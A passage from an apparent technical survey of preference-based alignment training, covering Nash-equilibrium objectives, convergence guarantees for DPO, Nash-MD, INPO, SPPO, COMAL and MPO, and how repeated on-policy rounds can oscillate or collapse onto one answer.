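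Ignoring the minority is sometimes right. If 51% of raters pick the correct dose of a medicine, the model shouldn't give the wrong dose 49% of the time. Always giving the majority's favourite is harder to defend when the user asks for a poem or a view on a contested question. The game treats both cases the same. Halpern and colleagues describe a separate defence of the equilibrium, based on raters' average utility.

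### Why no smooth payoff can match a target distribution

Xiao and colleagues proposed an alternative goal in 2024, called *preference matching*. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores r, a preference-matching policy gives each answer y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)). If raters split 60–40 between two answers, the policy gives the more popular answer 60% of the time and the other 40%.

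A game that gives a Condorcet winner all the probability can't do this, because under the Bradley-Terry model the answer with the highest score is a Condorcet winner. Shi and colleagues prove that giving up this property wouldn't help. They consider payoffs that equal a constant C when both players give the same answer, and f(π(i)/π(j)) when the first gives answer i and the second gives a different answer j, where π is the target policy and f is a smooth function. Neither C nor f may depend on the target or on the number of answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these payoffs include every smooth function of the preference probabilities. No such payoff makes every possible target the unique equilibrium of its game.

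We can see why by working out what f would have to be. For π to be the only equilibrium, it must earn the same payoff whichever answer the opponent gives. This means that

C π(j) + Σ π(i) f(π(i)/π(j)), summed over all i other than j,

must be the same for every j. It must also stay the same for every j if we change the target by moving a little probability between two other answers. The only smooth functions that allow this have the form f(x) = k log x + m + e/x, where k, m and e are constants.

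Substituting this into the sum gives a term −k log π(j), so k must be zero. It also gives a term [C − m + (n − 1)e] π(j), where n is the number of answers. This term must be zero for every n, so e must be zero and C must equal m. Every pair of answers then has the same payoff, so every policy is an equilibrium.

Shi and colleagues note an exception, which also follows from the algebra. If the payoff may depend on n, the number of possible answers, we can set k and m to zero, e to −1 and C to n − 1. For a 60–40 target with two answers, a player then earns 1 for giving the same answer as the opponent, −0.67 for giving the 60% answer against the 40% answer, and −1.5 for the reverse. A player who mixes the answers 60–40 averages exactly zero whatever the opponent does. This payoff isn't practical for a language model, because n is then the number of possible texts, which is enormous and usually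 unknown.

The theorem doesn't cover games with a KL penalty, which can match preferences in principle. The equilibrium is proportional to exp(r(y)) if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the payoff is the log-odds of the preference, the reference policy is uniform, and τ = 1. But a real reference policy is far from uniform, and its own probabilities would distort the result.

With the usual payoff, the KL penalty leaves minority answers some probability, but no single τ gives them the right amount for every preference split. For two answers and a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium reproduces a 60–40 preference split when τ is about 0.25 and a 90–10 split when τ is about 0.18. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium turns a 60–40 split into 73–27 and a 90–10 split into 98–2.

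## How fast algorithms approach their targets, and on what assumptions

A convergence rate is a formula for how far an algorithm can be from its target after a given amount of work. Theorems that measure work in updates often assume each update uses exact preference probabilities, which would take unlimited labels to obtain. Theorems also differ in how they measure distance from the target.

### What a rate measures

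Many theorems give convergence rates for the KL divergence between the target and the current policy. Others give them for the error in the fitted scores or in the model's weights. Close to the target, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of these errors, so a rate of 1/n in divergence is the same speed as a rate of 1/√n in scores.

For games, researchers often use the *duality gap*, which is the total the two players could gain if each switched to its best response while the other stayed put. A policy can be hard to beat, and so have a small gap, but still be very far from the equilibrium in KL divergence. If both players always answer A in the five-rater example, either could raise its win rate from 50% to 60% by switching to B, so the gap is 0.2. The KL divergence from the equilibrium to this policy is infinite, because the equilibrium always answers B and this policy never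 does.

The rate also depends on how much of the target we want to learn. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) compares two goals for RLHF with n preference comparisons. If the goal is to match the whole KL-regularized policy, the shortfall in its objective shrinks like 1/n. If the goal is only to identify the answer with the highest reward, the expected loss from picking the wrong one shrinks exponentially with n. Kang assumes that the true reward is among those the model can fit, and that the best answer's reward exceeds every alternative's by some minimum margin. The margin condition is hard to satisfy for long texts, where a light rewording of the best answer is nearly as good.

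No true reward underlies the five raters' preferences, but they show the same pattern. The typical error in the Bradley-Terry scores roughly halves when the number of labels per pair rises from 25 to 100, and halves again from 100 to 400. The chance that sampling noise puts B above A falls much faster, from 16% to 3% to about 0.01%. The fit soon becomes almost certain to rank A first, although most of the raters prefer B to A.

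### Offline and on-policy DPO

Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, often between answers from the starting model. In each round of on-policy DPO, the current model writes new pairs of answers, a rater labels them, and the developer minimizes the DPO loss on the new labels. The reference policy stays the same across rounds, because replacing it would change the target.

Drawing each round's answers from the updated model can make the data more informative as the model nears the target. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the starting model gives the better one 1% of the time, while the target gives it half the time. Two answers drawn from the starting model differ in only about 2% of pairs, so 1,000 pairs yield about 20 useful comparisons. If training on these raises the better answer's probability to 20%, 1,000 pairs from the updated model yield about 320. At the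 target, they would yield about 500.

Kim and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about coverage. They describe each answer by a list of numerical features and compare how much those features vary under the target and under the sampling policy. The coverage number κ is the largest ratio of the target variance to the sampling variance, so a high κ means poor coverage. In the two-answer example, the variance is 0.25 under the target and 0.0099 under the sampling policy, so κ is about 25.

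The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that the policy's log-probabilities, relative to the reference, are weighted sums of the features, and that some setting of the weights reproduces the target. Each batch must also exceed a size proportional to the worst κ possible given the starting distance. Under these conditions, the error in the weights very probably shrinks by at least a constant factor per round until it reaches a statistical floor proportional to 1/√n, where n is the batch size.

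The proof bounds the error one round at a time. If the current weights are within distance r of the target, a batch of n comparisons gives new weights whose squared error is at most a constant times κ(r)/n, up to logarithmic factors, where κ(r) is the largest coverage number within distance r of the target. A smaller error makes κ(r) smaller in the next round, which reduces the error again. Near the target, κ(r) is close to 1, and only the ordinary sampling error remains.

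A learner trained only on pairs from the starting model can't improve its coverage. Kim and colleagues prove that its worst-case error is at least of order √(κ/n), whatever method it uses.

Suppose κ is 10,000, the starting error is 5 and the developer wants an error of 0.1. Ignoring constants and the number of features, offline learning needs κ/0.1², or 1 million comparisons, while on-policy DPO needs about four rounds of 10,000, or 40,000. For an error of 0.01, offline learning needs 100 million and on-policy DPO about 1.8 million. High precision therefore takes many comparisons with either method, but offline learning needs many times more because of poor coverage. On-policy DPO still needs a large first batch, because that batch comes from the same starting model and has the same poor coverage.

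Better sampling can remove the dependence on κ. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution that spreads its samples across all the features. This needs only two rounds, but the developer has to compute a separate distribution over answers for every prompt.

These results describe how fast training reaches a target that the rater defines. Kim and colleagues assume that labels follow the true preference probabilities and note that otherwise "the learned preferences will end up converging to that of the oracle" (the rater). On-policy training would then also converge faster to the rater's mistakes. If preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting scores also shift as the sampling distribution changes, so the target changes between rounds.

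The same trade-off appears when a reward model supplies exact score differences instead of noisy wins and losses. Kim and colleagues prove that on-policy reward distillation can then reach an error of order 1/n instead of 1/√n, but it never falls below the reward model's own error.

### Why self-play can circle an equilibrium

The simplest way to look for the equilibrium of a preference game is to let the model play against itself and reinforce the answers that win. If η is the step size, the *multiplicative weights* update is

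π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp[η (Pπ_t)(y)],

where (Pπ_t)(y) is again the win rate of answer y against the current policy. It is a form of *mirror descent*, a family of methods that take small steps and penalize each one for moving far from the current policy.

In the earlier two-to-one cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the equilibrium mixes the three answers equally. If the model starts by giving A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, C becomes more common at first because it beats A. B then grows because it beats C, and A grows because it beats B. With a step size of 6, C reaches 61% after four updates, B reaches 76% after nine and A reaches 87% after fourteen. After this full cycle, the model is further from the equilibrium than when it started.

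A smaller step slows this drift but can't reverse it. Taking logarithms of the update gives

KL(π\* ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(π\* ‖ π_t) − η P(π\* beats π_t) + log Σ π_t(y) exp[η (Pπ_t)(y)].

In this cycle the uniform policy π\* wins half of its comparisons against any opponent, so the second term is −η/2. The last term is at least η/2, because the logarithm of an average of exponentials is never less than the average of the exponents, and π_t wins half the time against itself. The two terms therefore sum to at least zero, so the divergence can't fall.

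The average of the policies behaves much better. In the example, the first fourteen policies, including the starting one, average 33% A, 38% B and 29% C. The general explanation uses *regret*, the number of additional comparisons the best single answer would have won against the same sequence of opponents. In self-play the model wins half the time in every round, and an answer's average win rate against the past policies equals its win rate against their average. Regret per round is therefore the amount by which the best answer's win rate against the average policy exceeds ½. With suitably small steps, regret grows no faster than √T over T rounds, so this excess shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

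*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding result for a broader class of games. Last-iterate convergence is important for language models because, to use the average policy, a developer would have to store every past model and pick one at random for each answer. Averaging the models' weights would take less storage, but it generally produces a different policy.

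Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, introduced SPPO, a practical method based on multiplicative weights. SPPO trains each answer's log-ratio, log[π(y)/π_t(y)], towards η times the amount by which the answer's estimated win rate exceeds ½. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, tested SPPO on a small game with a cycle of 90–10 and 80–20 majorities. SPPO circled the equilibrium, as did mirror descent and repeated rounds of IPO.

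### How Nash-MD settles down

The KL penalty can stop the circling by pulling the model back towards the reference policy. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, does this in two steps. It first mixes the current policy with the reference:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ).

It then reinforces the answers that do well against this mixture:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp[η (Pm_t)(y)].

Munos and colleagues prove that if π\* is the regularized Nash equilibrium, every update satisfies

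KL(π\* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π\* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The mixing step contributes the factor 1 − ητ and terms involving divergences from the reference. The reinforcement step adds η times the difference between ½ and π\*'s win rate against the mixture m_t, plus an error of at most 2η² because the step has a finite size. The divergence and win-rate terms together equal η times the difference between ½ and π\*'s regularized payoff against m_t. That payoff is at least ½ because π\* is the equilibrium, so the sum of these terms is never positive and the proof can drop it.

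A constant step size would leave an error of up to 2η/τ. Munos and colleagues instead shrink the step over time, with η_t = 2/[τ(t + 2)], and obtain

KL(π\* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/[τ²(T + 1)].

After 1,000 updates, the bound is 0.008 for τ = 1 and 0.80 for τ = 0.1. It reaches 0.01 after about 800 updates for τ = 1 and about 80,000 for τ = 0.1. In the five-rater example with τ = 0.1, a uniform starting policy is only 0.30 from the equilibrium, and the bound stays above that distance until about 2,700 updates. A weak penalty makes the majority's choice, B, the most likely answer, but it also makes the guarantee much weaker.

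These numbers are upper bounds from the proof and may greatly overstate the time required. Liu and colleagues analyse a close relative of Nash-MD in which the opponent is the current policy instead of the mixture. They prove that, with a suitable constant step size η, each update multiplies the divergence by at most 1 − ητ/2. For τ = 0.1, each update removes at least about 1% of the divergence, so reducing it from 0.30 to 0.01 takes at most about 350 updates.

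Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, turned this second version into a method that needs only comparisons, called INPO. The current model writes both answers, and training minimizes

(log[π(y_w)/m_t(y_w)] − log[π(y_l)/m_t(y_l)] − η/2)².

As in IPO, the labels average out when raters disagree, so with enough data, minimizing the loss gives the exact update. The developer doesn't have to estimate an answer's win rate against the whole policy, which SPPO requires.

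Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of 32 max(Lτ, 1)²/[τ²(T + 1)] for the last policy, where L is the largest possible size of a log-ratio to the reference. L can be large for long texts. If training makes every word of a 200-word answer 28% more likely, the log-ratio is about 50. With L = 50 and τ = 0.1, the bound is 100 times Nash-MD's.

### Reaching the equilibrium without the penalty

Nash-MD and INPO approach the regularized equilibrium, which a policy further from the reference can beat. Two later methods remove this limitation by moving the reference. COMAL solves the regularized game, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. MPO, from *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), uses the same idea and replaces its reference, called the "magnet", after a set number of updates.

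Let π_n be the current reference, π_{n+1} the equilibrium of the game regularized towards it, and π\* an equilibrium of the game without a penalty. Since π_{n+1} is the best response to itself, the formula for the shortfall of a KL-regularized objective gives

KL(π\* ‖ π_{n+1}) = KL(π\* ‖ π_n) − KL(π_{n+1} ‖ π_n) − [P(π\* beats π_{n+1}) − ½]/τ.

The last bracket is never negative, because π\* wins at least half the time against any policy. Every change of reference therefore brings the model closer to π\*, even if τ stays fixed. For the five raters with τ = 0.1, B's probability is 64% after the first game, 83% after the second, 93% after the third and 97% after the fourth.

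Wang and colleagues prove that MPO converges linearly for each regularized game, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per update. For the original game, both they and Liu and colleagues prove that the last policy converges in the limit, but give no rate for the sequence of references. COMAL's theorem also assumes that some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. This rules out any prompt with a Condorcet winner, including the five-rater example, although the identity above still applies there. MPO's theorem instead requires a starting policy that gives every answer a positive probability.

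When the reference moves, the penalty no longer keeps the model near its original behaviour, which was one of the reasons for having a penalty.

### What sampled comparisons add

The game theorems so far assume exact win rates. In practice, an algorithm learns about the preference matrix from one noisy comparison at a time, which makes last-iterate convergence harder. To find out whether another answer beats B, the algorithm has to keep trying other answers, which makes its current policy worse.

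Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games*, show that the last policy can converge faster when each player sees the other's choice. If players see only the result, the last policy's duality gap after t comparisons can't in general shrink faster than t^(−1/3) in expectation, or t^(−1/4) with high probability, although the average policy can achieve t^(−1/2). In preference learning, the algorithm knows both answers in every comparison. Hait and colleagues prove that the last policy can then match the t^(−1/2) rate, with a bound of order d²/√t for d possible answers.

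*Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) improves this to √(d/t), which no algorithm can beat in the worst case except by constants and logarithmic factors. The method builds on a technique from Cai and colleagues, in which a hidden learner updates its own policy and the policy actually played is a running average of the hidden ones. The last policy played is therefore an average, so it has the average's convergence guarantee.

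With 100 answers and a desired gap of 0.01, the new bound requires on the order of a million comparisons, and the earlier one a trillion. But the omitted constants are large. With three answers and a 10% chance of failure allowed, the first phase in Zhang's proof takes over 7 million comparisons and guarantees only that the gap is at most half its largest possible value. These results also treat every answer separately, so for a language model d would be the number of possible texts. They show that seeing both answers removes a barrier in principle, but they don't predict how many comparisons training a language model would take.

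### Experiments on language models

Kim and colleagues compared offline and on-policy DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using labels from a reward model. Three passes of offline training raised the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which a GPT-4 model judges, from 32.0% to 41.3%. Three rounds of on-policy training raised it from the same starting point to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. The larger on-policy gain fits the theory, but on-policy training also used newly labelled answers in every round, so better coverage may not explain the whole gain. A win rate also doesn't measure the distance to the target. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the offline model scored 57.2 and the on-policy model 55.5.

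Zhang and colleagues report a larger gain for INPO. Starting from a Llama-3-8B model with a win rate of 16.0% on the same benchmark, INPO reached 42.6% after three rounds, compared with 32.8% for SPPO and 28.5% for iterated DPO. A preference model supplied the labels for all three. INPO's convergence theorem can't explain this gain. The equilibrium's regularized payoff against the reference is at least ½, so the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the reference is at most 1/(2τ). After three updates, INPO's bound is still at least 8/τ², which is far larger than 1/(2τ) for any realistic τ.

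Liu and colleagues ran up to 42 rounds on the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2-1.5B. COMAL's best version beat the best versions of INPO in 51.3% and 55.2% of comparisons, depending on INPO's settings, and DPO in 70.6%. The judge was the same AI model that had labelled the training data. This is a reasonable way to test whether an algorithm optimizes a given set of preferences, but provides no independent evidence that the answers are better.

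### The guarantees side by side

The table covers only mathematical guarantees. None of them applies to the full training of a neural network, and all the game results assume the policy can give each answer any probability.

| Algorithm | Target | Proven rate | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | KL-regularized optimum for Bradley-Terry rewards | Error in weights at least of order √(κ/n) in the worst case | Bradley-Terry preferences; all pairs come from the starting model |
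| On-policy DPO | Same as offline DPO | Error shrinks geometrically per round to a floor of order 1/√n | Bradley-Terry preferences; exact rater; target within the policy class; large batches |
| Nash-MD | Regularized equilibrium | KL divergence of last policy at most 8/[τ²(T + 1)] | Exact win rates |
| INPO | Regularized equilibrium | KL divergence of last policy at most 32 max(Lτ, 1)²/[τ²(T + 1)] | Exact updates; bounded log-ratios |
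| Multiplicative weights, the basis of SPPO | Unregularized equilibrium | Gap of average policy of order 1/√T; last policy can cycle | Exact win rates; suitable step size |
| COMAL | Unregularized equilibrium | Last policy converges, with no overall rate | Exact solution of each regularized game; an equilibrium that uses every answer |
| MPO | Unregularized equilibrium | Geometric within each regularized game; no overall rate | Exact win rates; starting policy that uses every answer |
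| Zhang's phased algorithm | Unregularized equilibrium | Gap of last policy of order √(d/t), up to logarithms | Sampled comparisons; both answers visible; d separate answers |

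## Retraining on the model's own answers: fixed points, cycles and collapse

Developers who train on-policy in rounds often also replace the reference policy with a more recent model. Either practice can change the target between rounds, so even if every round reaches its target exactly, the sequence of models can cycle or narrow to a single answer.

*Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025), which trains models in stages, explains that keeping the original reference can make the loss hard to optimize, because that reference may give almost no probability to the answers preferred in later stages. But *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that replacing the reference with the current model passes on any distortion that noisy labels have caused.

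### A model of repeated rounds

Chen and colleagues describe these practices with two settings between 0 and 1. The first, α, controls how closely the reference follows the current model. The second, λ, is the share of compared answers that come from the current model, while the rest come from a fixed distribution π₀. In round t, the reference is proportional to π_t(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α), and the sampling distribution is

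μ_t(y) = λ π_t(y) + (1−λ) π₀(y).

One round of IPO then gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α) exp[(Pμ_t)(y)/τ],

where (Pμ_t)(y) is the win rate of answer y against answers drawn from μ_t. Chen and colleagues write β for 1/τ. They assume that each round has unlimited labels and that training reaches the IPO target exactly.

If α and λ are both zero, every round has the same target, so a second round changes nothing. If both are 1, the formula becomes the multiplicative weights update that SPPO is based on, with a step size of 1/τ.

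### Where the rounds can settle

Suppose all the compared answers come from the current model, so λ = 1. A policy π that the update leaves unchanged must satisfy

log π(y) = α log π(y) + (1−α) log π_ref(y) + (Pπ)(y)/τ + a constant.

If α is below 1, we can subtract α log π(y) from both sides and divide by 1−α, which gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp[(Pπ)(y)/(τ(1−α))].

This is the regularized Nash equilibrium with a KL coefficient of τ(1−α) instead of τ. Refreshing the reference therefore weakens the anchor to the original model. At τ = 1 and α = 0.9, the fixed point is the same as at τ = 0.1 with no refreshing. For the five raters and a uniform original reference, increasing α from 0 to 0.9 at τ = 1 raises B's probability from 36% to 64% and cuts C's from 27% to 5%.

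The next table shows the five-rater example round by round, with τ = 0.1, α = 0, λ = 1 and a uniform starting policy.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Fixed point | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The first round gives the one-round IPO target, which favours A. The resulting model rarely answers C, so B becomes the most likely answer in the second round. Whether the released model usually answers A or B therefore depends on whether the developer stops after one round or two.

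Mixing in older answers moves the fixed point back towards the one-round result. If half the opponents always come from a uniform distribution, the rounds settle at 46% A, 51% B and 3% C.

### Why the model may never settle

The same procedure can fail when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, which is a = 0.3 above an even split. With a uniform reference, giving each answer a third of the time is a fixed point.

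To see whether the rounds return to this point after a small disturbance, suppose the three probabilities differ from a third by d_A, d_B and d_C, which sum to zero. A does better against B and worse against C, so its win rate changes by a(d_B − d_C). With α = 0 and λ = 1, the update divides this change by τ. Near the uniform policy, a small change in an answer's exponent changes its probability by a third as much, so A's new deviation is

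a(d_B − d_C)/(3τ).

The deviations of B and C follow the same pattern. Because the original deviations sum to zero, the squares of their three pairwise differences add up to three times the sum of the squared deviations. Each round therefore multiplies the overall size of the deviation by a/(√3 τ). The deviation grows if τ is below a/√3, which is 0.173 for this cycle. This matches the condition that Chen and colleagues prove.

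At τ = 0.1, small deviations from the uniform policy grow by a factor of 1.73 per round. If the model starts by giving A half the time and B and C a quarter each, it gives A 80% of the time after four rounds, C 91% after five, B 90% after six and A 89% after seven. Each of the last three models wins between 70% and 73% of comparisons with the model before it. A developer who tested each new model only against its predecessor would see large improvements every time, although the models are cycling through the same three answers.

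Chen and colleagues also prove that the rounds converge to a unique fixed point from any starting policy that gives every answer some probability if

α + λ‖P − ½‖/(2τ) < 1.

Here P − ½ is the preference matrix with one half subtracted from every entry, and ‖P − ½‖ is the largest factor by which this matrix can stretch a vector. For the 80–20 cycle, this norm is √3 a, or 0.52. With α = 0 and λ = 1, the condition therefore guarantees convergence for τ above 0.26.

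The two thresholds differ because the proof has to cover every policy, including those where the model splits its answers evenly between two options. Probabilities are most sensitive there, so the proof uses a factor of one half instead of one third. When τ is between 0.173 and 0.26, small deviations from the uniform policy die out, but the theorem doesn't cover large ones. At τ = 0.2, a model that starts by almost always answering A still spirals towards the uniform policy.

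If the developer doesn't know the preferences, the guarantee requires a τ far too large to be useful. With K possible answers, Chen and colleagues can only bound ‖P − ½‖ by (K − 1)/2. For 1,000 answers, with α = 0 and λ = 1, τ must be about 250, and IPO would then hardly change the model.

### Refreshing slowly with a strong penalty

For other settings, each round multiplies a small deviation from the uniform policy by

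√(α² + a²λ²/(3τ²)).

If α = 1 and some comparisons use the current model's answers, this factor is above 1 for every τ. Chen and colleagues conclude that refreshing the reference makes oscillation more likely, and recommend a smaller α. They are right if τ stays the same, but changing α also changes the fixed-point formula, so a fairer comparison keeps τ(1−α) constant. The next table makes this comparison for the 80–20 cycle with λ = 1 and τ(1−α) = 0.1.

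| α | τ | Growth of a small deviation per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.92 |

When the reference is not refreshed, the model cycles. With α = 0.75 or 0.9, it converges, because the larger τ makes each round a smaller step. When λ = 1, Chen and colleagues' formula is the update that INPO approximates, with a step size of 1/τ and a KL coefficient of τ(1−α). Partly refreshing the reference can therefore help a developer reach a weakly regularized equilibrium, if the penalty in each round is strong enough.

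Repeated DPO follows the same pattern but oscillates at larger values of τ. Near an even split, Bradley-Terry scores differ by about four times as much as win rates do, so with α = 0 and λ = 1 the threshold for the 80–20 cycle rises from 0.173 to 0.69. Kim and colleagues note that standard implementations set τ between 0.01 and 0.1. At τ = 0.1, even a cycle of 55–45 majorities would make the uniform policy unstable. But real training often stops well short of each round's target, so a model may move too little per round to oscillate.

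Chen and colleagues' convergence guarantee for DPO is much weaker than the one for IPO. With three answers, no refreshing and half the comparison answers drawn from a uniform distribution, the DPO guarantee requires τ to be above 72 at least.

### Collapse onto one answer

Repeated rounds can also settle on a model that almost always gives the same answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, and these are the only two answers. A's win rate is 0.1 higher than B's against any mix of opponents, so each round changes the log-odds of A over B to

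α × (current log-odds) + (1−α) × (reference log-odds) + 0.1/τ.

If α is below 1, the log-odds settle at the original reference's value plus 0.1/[τ(1−α)]. With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the model eventually gives A 73% of the time when α = 0, 88% when α = 0.5 and 99.995% when α = 0.9. If α = 1, the log-odds rise by 1 every round without limit, and A reaches 99.3% after five rounds. The raters' preferences stay the same throughout, with 40% preferring B.

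Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of answers, assuming that preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and that each answer is more likely than the next-ranked one to win against some particular opponent. When α = 1 and at least some comparison answers come from the fixed distribution, the top answer's probability approaches 1. When α is below 1, every answer keeps some probability, but the top answer's share can still come arbitrarily close to 1 if τ(1−α) is small enough.

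They also argue that a more diverse reference can't fundamentally prevent this concentration, because repeated rounds dilute its influence. The two-answer formula shows that this claim is too strong. When α is below 1, the original reference's log-odds remain in full in the limit. They stop mattering only if the preference term is much larger. In the earlier pair of 200-word answers, the reference favours one by 28,000 to 1, and a 60–40 preference for the other would overcome this only if τ(1−α) were below about 0.01.

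When there is a Condorcet winner, concentration is the intended result of COMAL and MPO, which move the reference deliberately, rather than a failure of the algorithm. The drawback is easiest to see when a model offers several answers and the user picks one. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) shows that Nash training can produce a nearly deterministic policy, whose extra samples are almost all copies of the first. In some cases, its guaranteed win rate against a rival offering one answer stays barely above 50%, however many samples the user sees. The paper proves that a policy trained for k samples can instead guarantee a win rate of k/(k + 1), which is 80% for four samples.

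### Penalizing distance from the previous model

The same narrowing happens when a fixed reward model scores the answers. Kim and colleagues examine REBEL, a form of reward distillation that measures log-ratios from the previous round's model. If every round reaches its target, each one therefore multiplies the policy by exp(r/τ) again. After K rounds the policy is

π_K(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp[K r(y)/τ],

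where π₀ is now the original model. Ten rounds at τ = 1 give the same result as one round at τ = 0.1. With the five raters' Bradley-Terry scores and a uniform starting policy, A's probability rises from 51% after the first round to 95% after the tenth. The average reward keeps rising too, so a developer who tracks only that number would see nothing wrong.

Kim and colleagues propose two remedies. The first measures the log-ratios relative to the original model in every round. The second keeps the previous model as the reference but subtracts τ_c log[π_k(y)/π₀(y)] from the reward, where π_k is the current model. If τ stays constant and τ_c is no larger than τ, the second remedy is equivalent to refreshing the reference with α = 1 − τ_c/τ. The policy then converges to the usual KL-regularized optimum with coefficient τ_c, so it can still become very concentrated if τ_c is small.

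### Simulations with HelpSteer ratings

Chen and colleagues tested their predictions on HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rated 35,331 model answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with at least four answers and chose four at random for each. For every pair of answers, they picked one of the five attributes at random and used the logistic function to convert the difference in ratings into a win probability, so an answer rated one point higher on that attribute wins 73% of the time.

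This produced 118 preference matrices with cycles (1.6% of the total) and 4,924 that satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Chen and colleagues dropped the remaining third. The cycles come partly from how the matrices were constructed, because one pair may be judged on correctness and the next on verbosity. The 1.6% therefore doesn't measure how often people's actual choices form cycles.

For each matrix, the experiments started from a uniform policy and applied the exact update 3,000 times, with different values of α, τ and λ across runs. On the cyclic matrices, the answers' probabilities kept varying over time. The average variation grew with α and with λ/τ, but it differed greatly between matrices. On the transitive matrices, the entropy of the final policy fell close to zero as α or 1/τ increased, meaning that the model almost always gave the same answer.

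The on-policy share, λ, had a less consistent effect. Chen and colleagues' theory suggests that a larger λ speeds up collapse, but in the simulations it slightly raised the final entropy. This is possible because λ only changes which answers are used for comparison, and the best answer's lead can be smaller against the model's own answers than against a fixed mix. For repeated DPO, the size of the oscillations depended mainly on τ and λ, and little on α.

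Their example of an IPO policy that oscillates without converging, at α = 0.9 and λ/τ = 0.4, is doubtful. For the matrix they give, a calculation like the one for the 80–20 cycle implies that small deviations from the fixed point shrink by about 10% per round, so the oscillations should die out.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the simulations with preferences estimated from only five simulated comparisons per pair. The same patterns appeared, although the timing and size of the swings varied between samples. They drew each sample once and reused it in every round, whereas a developer who collects new labels would get different errors each round. More importantly, each simulated policy is a list of four probabilities rather than a language model, and a real model trained for a handful of rounds may never get close to the behaviour that appears over 3,000 rounds.

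### Evidence from language models

Experiments on language models provide only indirect evidence. Kim and colleagues ran REBEL for five rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 40.8% after the first round to 43.8% after the third, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth. With the corrected reward, the win rate rose from 39.0% to 44.1% and was still improving in the fifth round.

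Kim and colleagues see the decline as the degradation they predicted, but the drop is less than one percentage point, and a win rate doesn't measure how varied the answers are. Their settings also fit this explanation poorly. For REBEL, they used τ = 10⁻⁶ in the first round, 10⁻⁴ in the second and 10⁻² after that. If every round had reached its target, almost all of the concentration would have happened in the first round, and the last two rounds would have added only about 0.02% to the total exponent.

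*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) tested whether repeated DPO amplifies two personality traits, "lucky" and misanthropic, in Qwen3-4B. Neither trait grew stronger when each cycle restarted from the initial model and used it as the reference. This fits the prediction that a fixed anchor limits drift, but the experiment did not measure the range of answers to a prompt.

Developers can also change the preferences between rounds. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) split the log-odds of each preference into a part that a single score can represent and a cyclic part. In round t, their method multiplies the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part by 1 − 1/√t. They prove that the average policy approaches the equilibrium of the full game as the number of rounds grows.

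In the main experiments, though, the language models trained for only three rounds, with the cyclic part weighted at 0, 0.29 and 0.42, so none of them trained on the full preferences. With a preference model built on Gemma-2B-it, the changing weights gave a peak length-adjusted win rate of 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 1.75 points above the version with constant weights. The same method reached 52.20% when it trained a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-it. These win rates don't measure how close any of the models came to the equilibrium.

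The evidence of collapse is clearer in training that doesn't use preferences. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) measured the model's entropy directly during reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It reports that entropy fell sharply early in training when there was no KL penalty, and that a penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0001 reduced the problem.

Retraining can narrow a model even when nobody chooses between its answers. *No Model Required* (2026) describes earlier findings that models trained repeatedly on their own text gradually lose rarer kinds of output. Chen and colleagues' formula does not account for this loss. If raters were indifferent between all answers and α = 1, the formula would leave the policy unchanged, but a real model trained on a finite sample of its own text can lose any answer missing from that sample.

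## When raters disagree: what each target does with their differences

Two people who compare the same answers often disagree, and usually neither has made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the individual judgements behind two public datasets that normally show only a combined verdict. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs, and a higher score counts as a preference. The paper classed a pair as divided if raters favoured different answers and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided.

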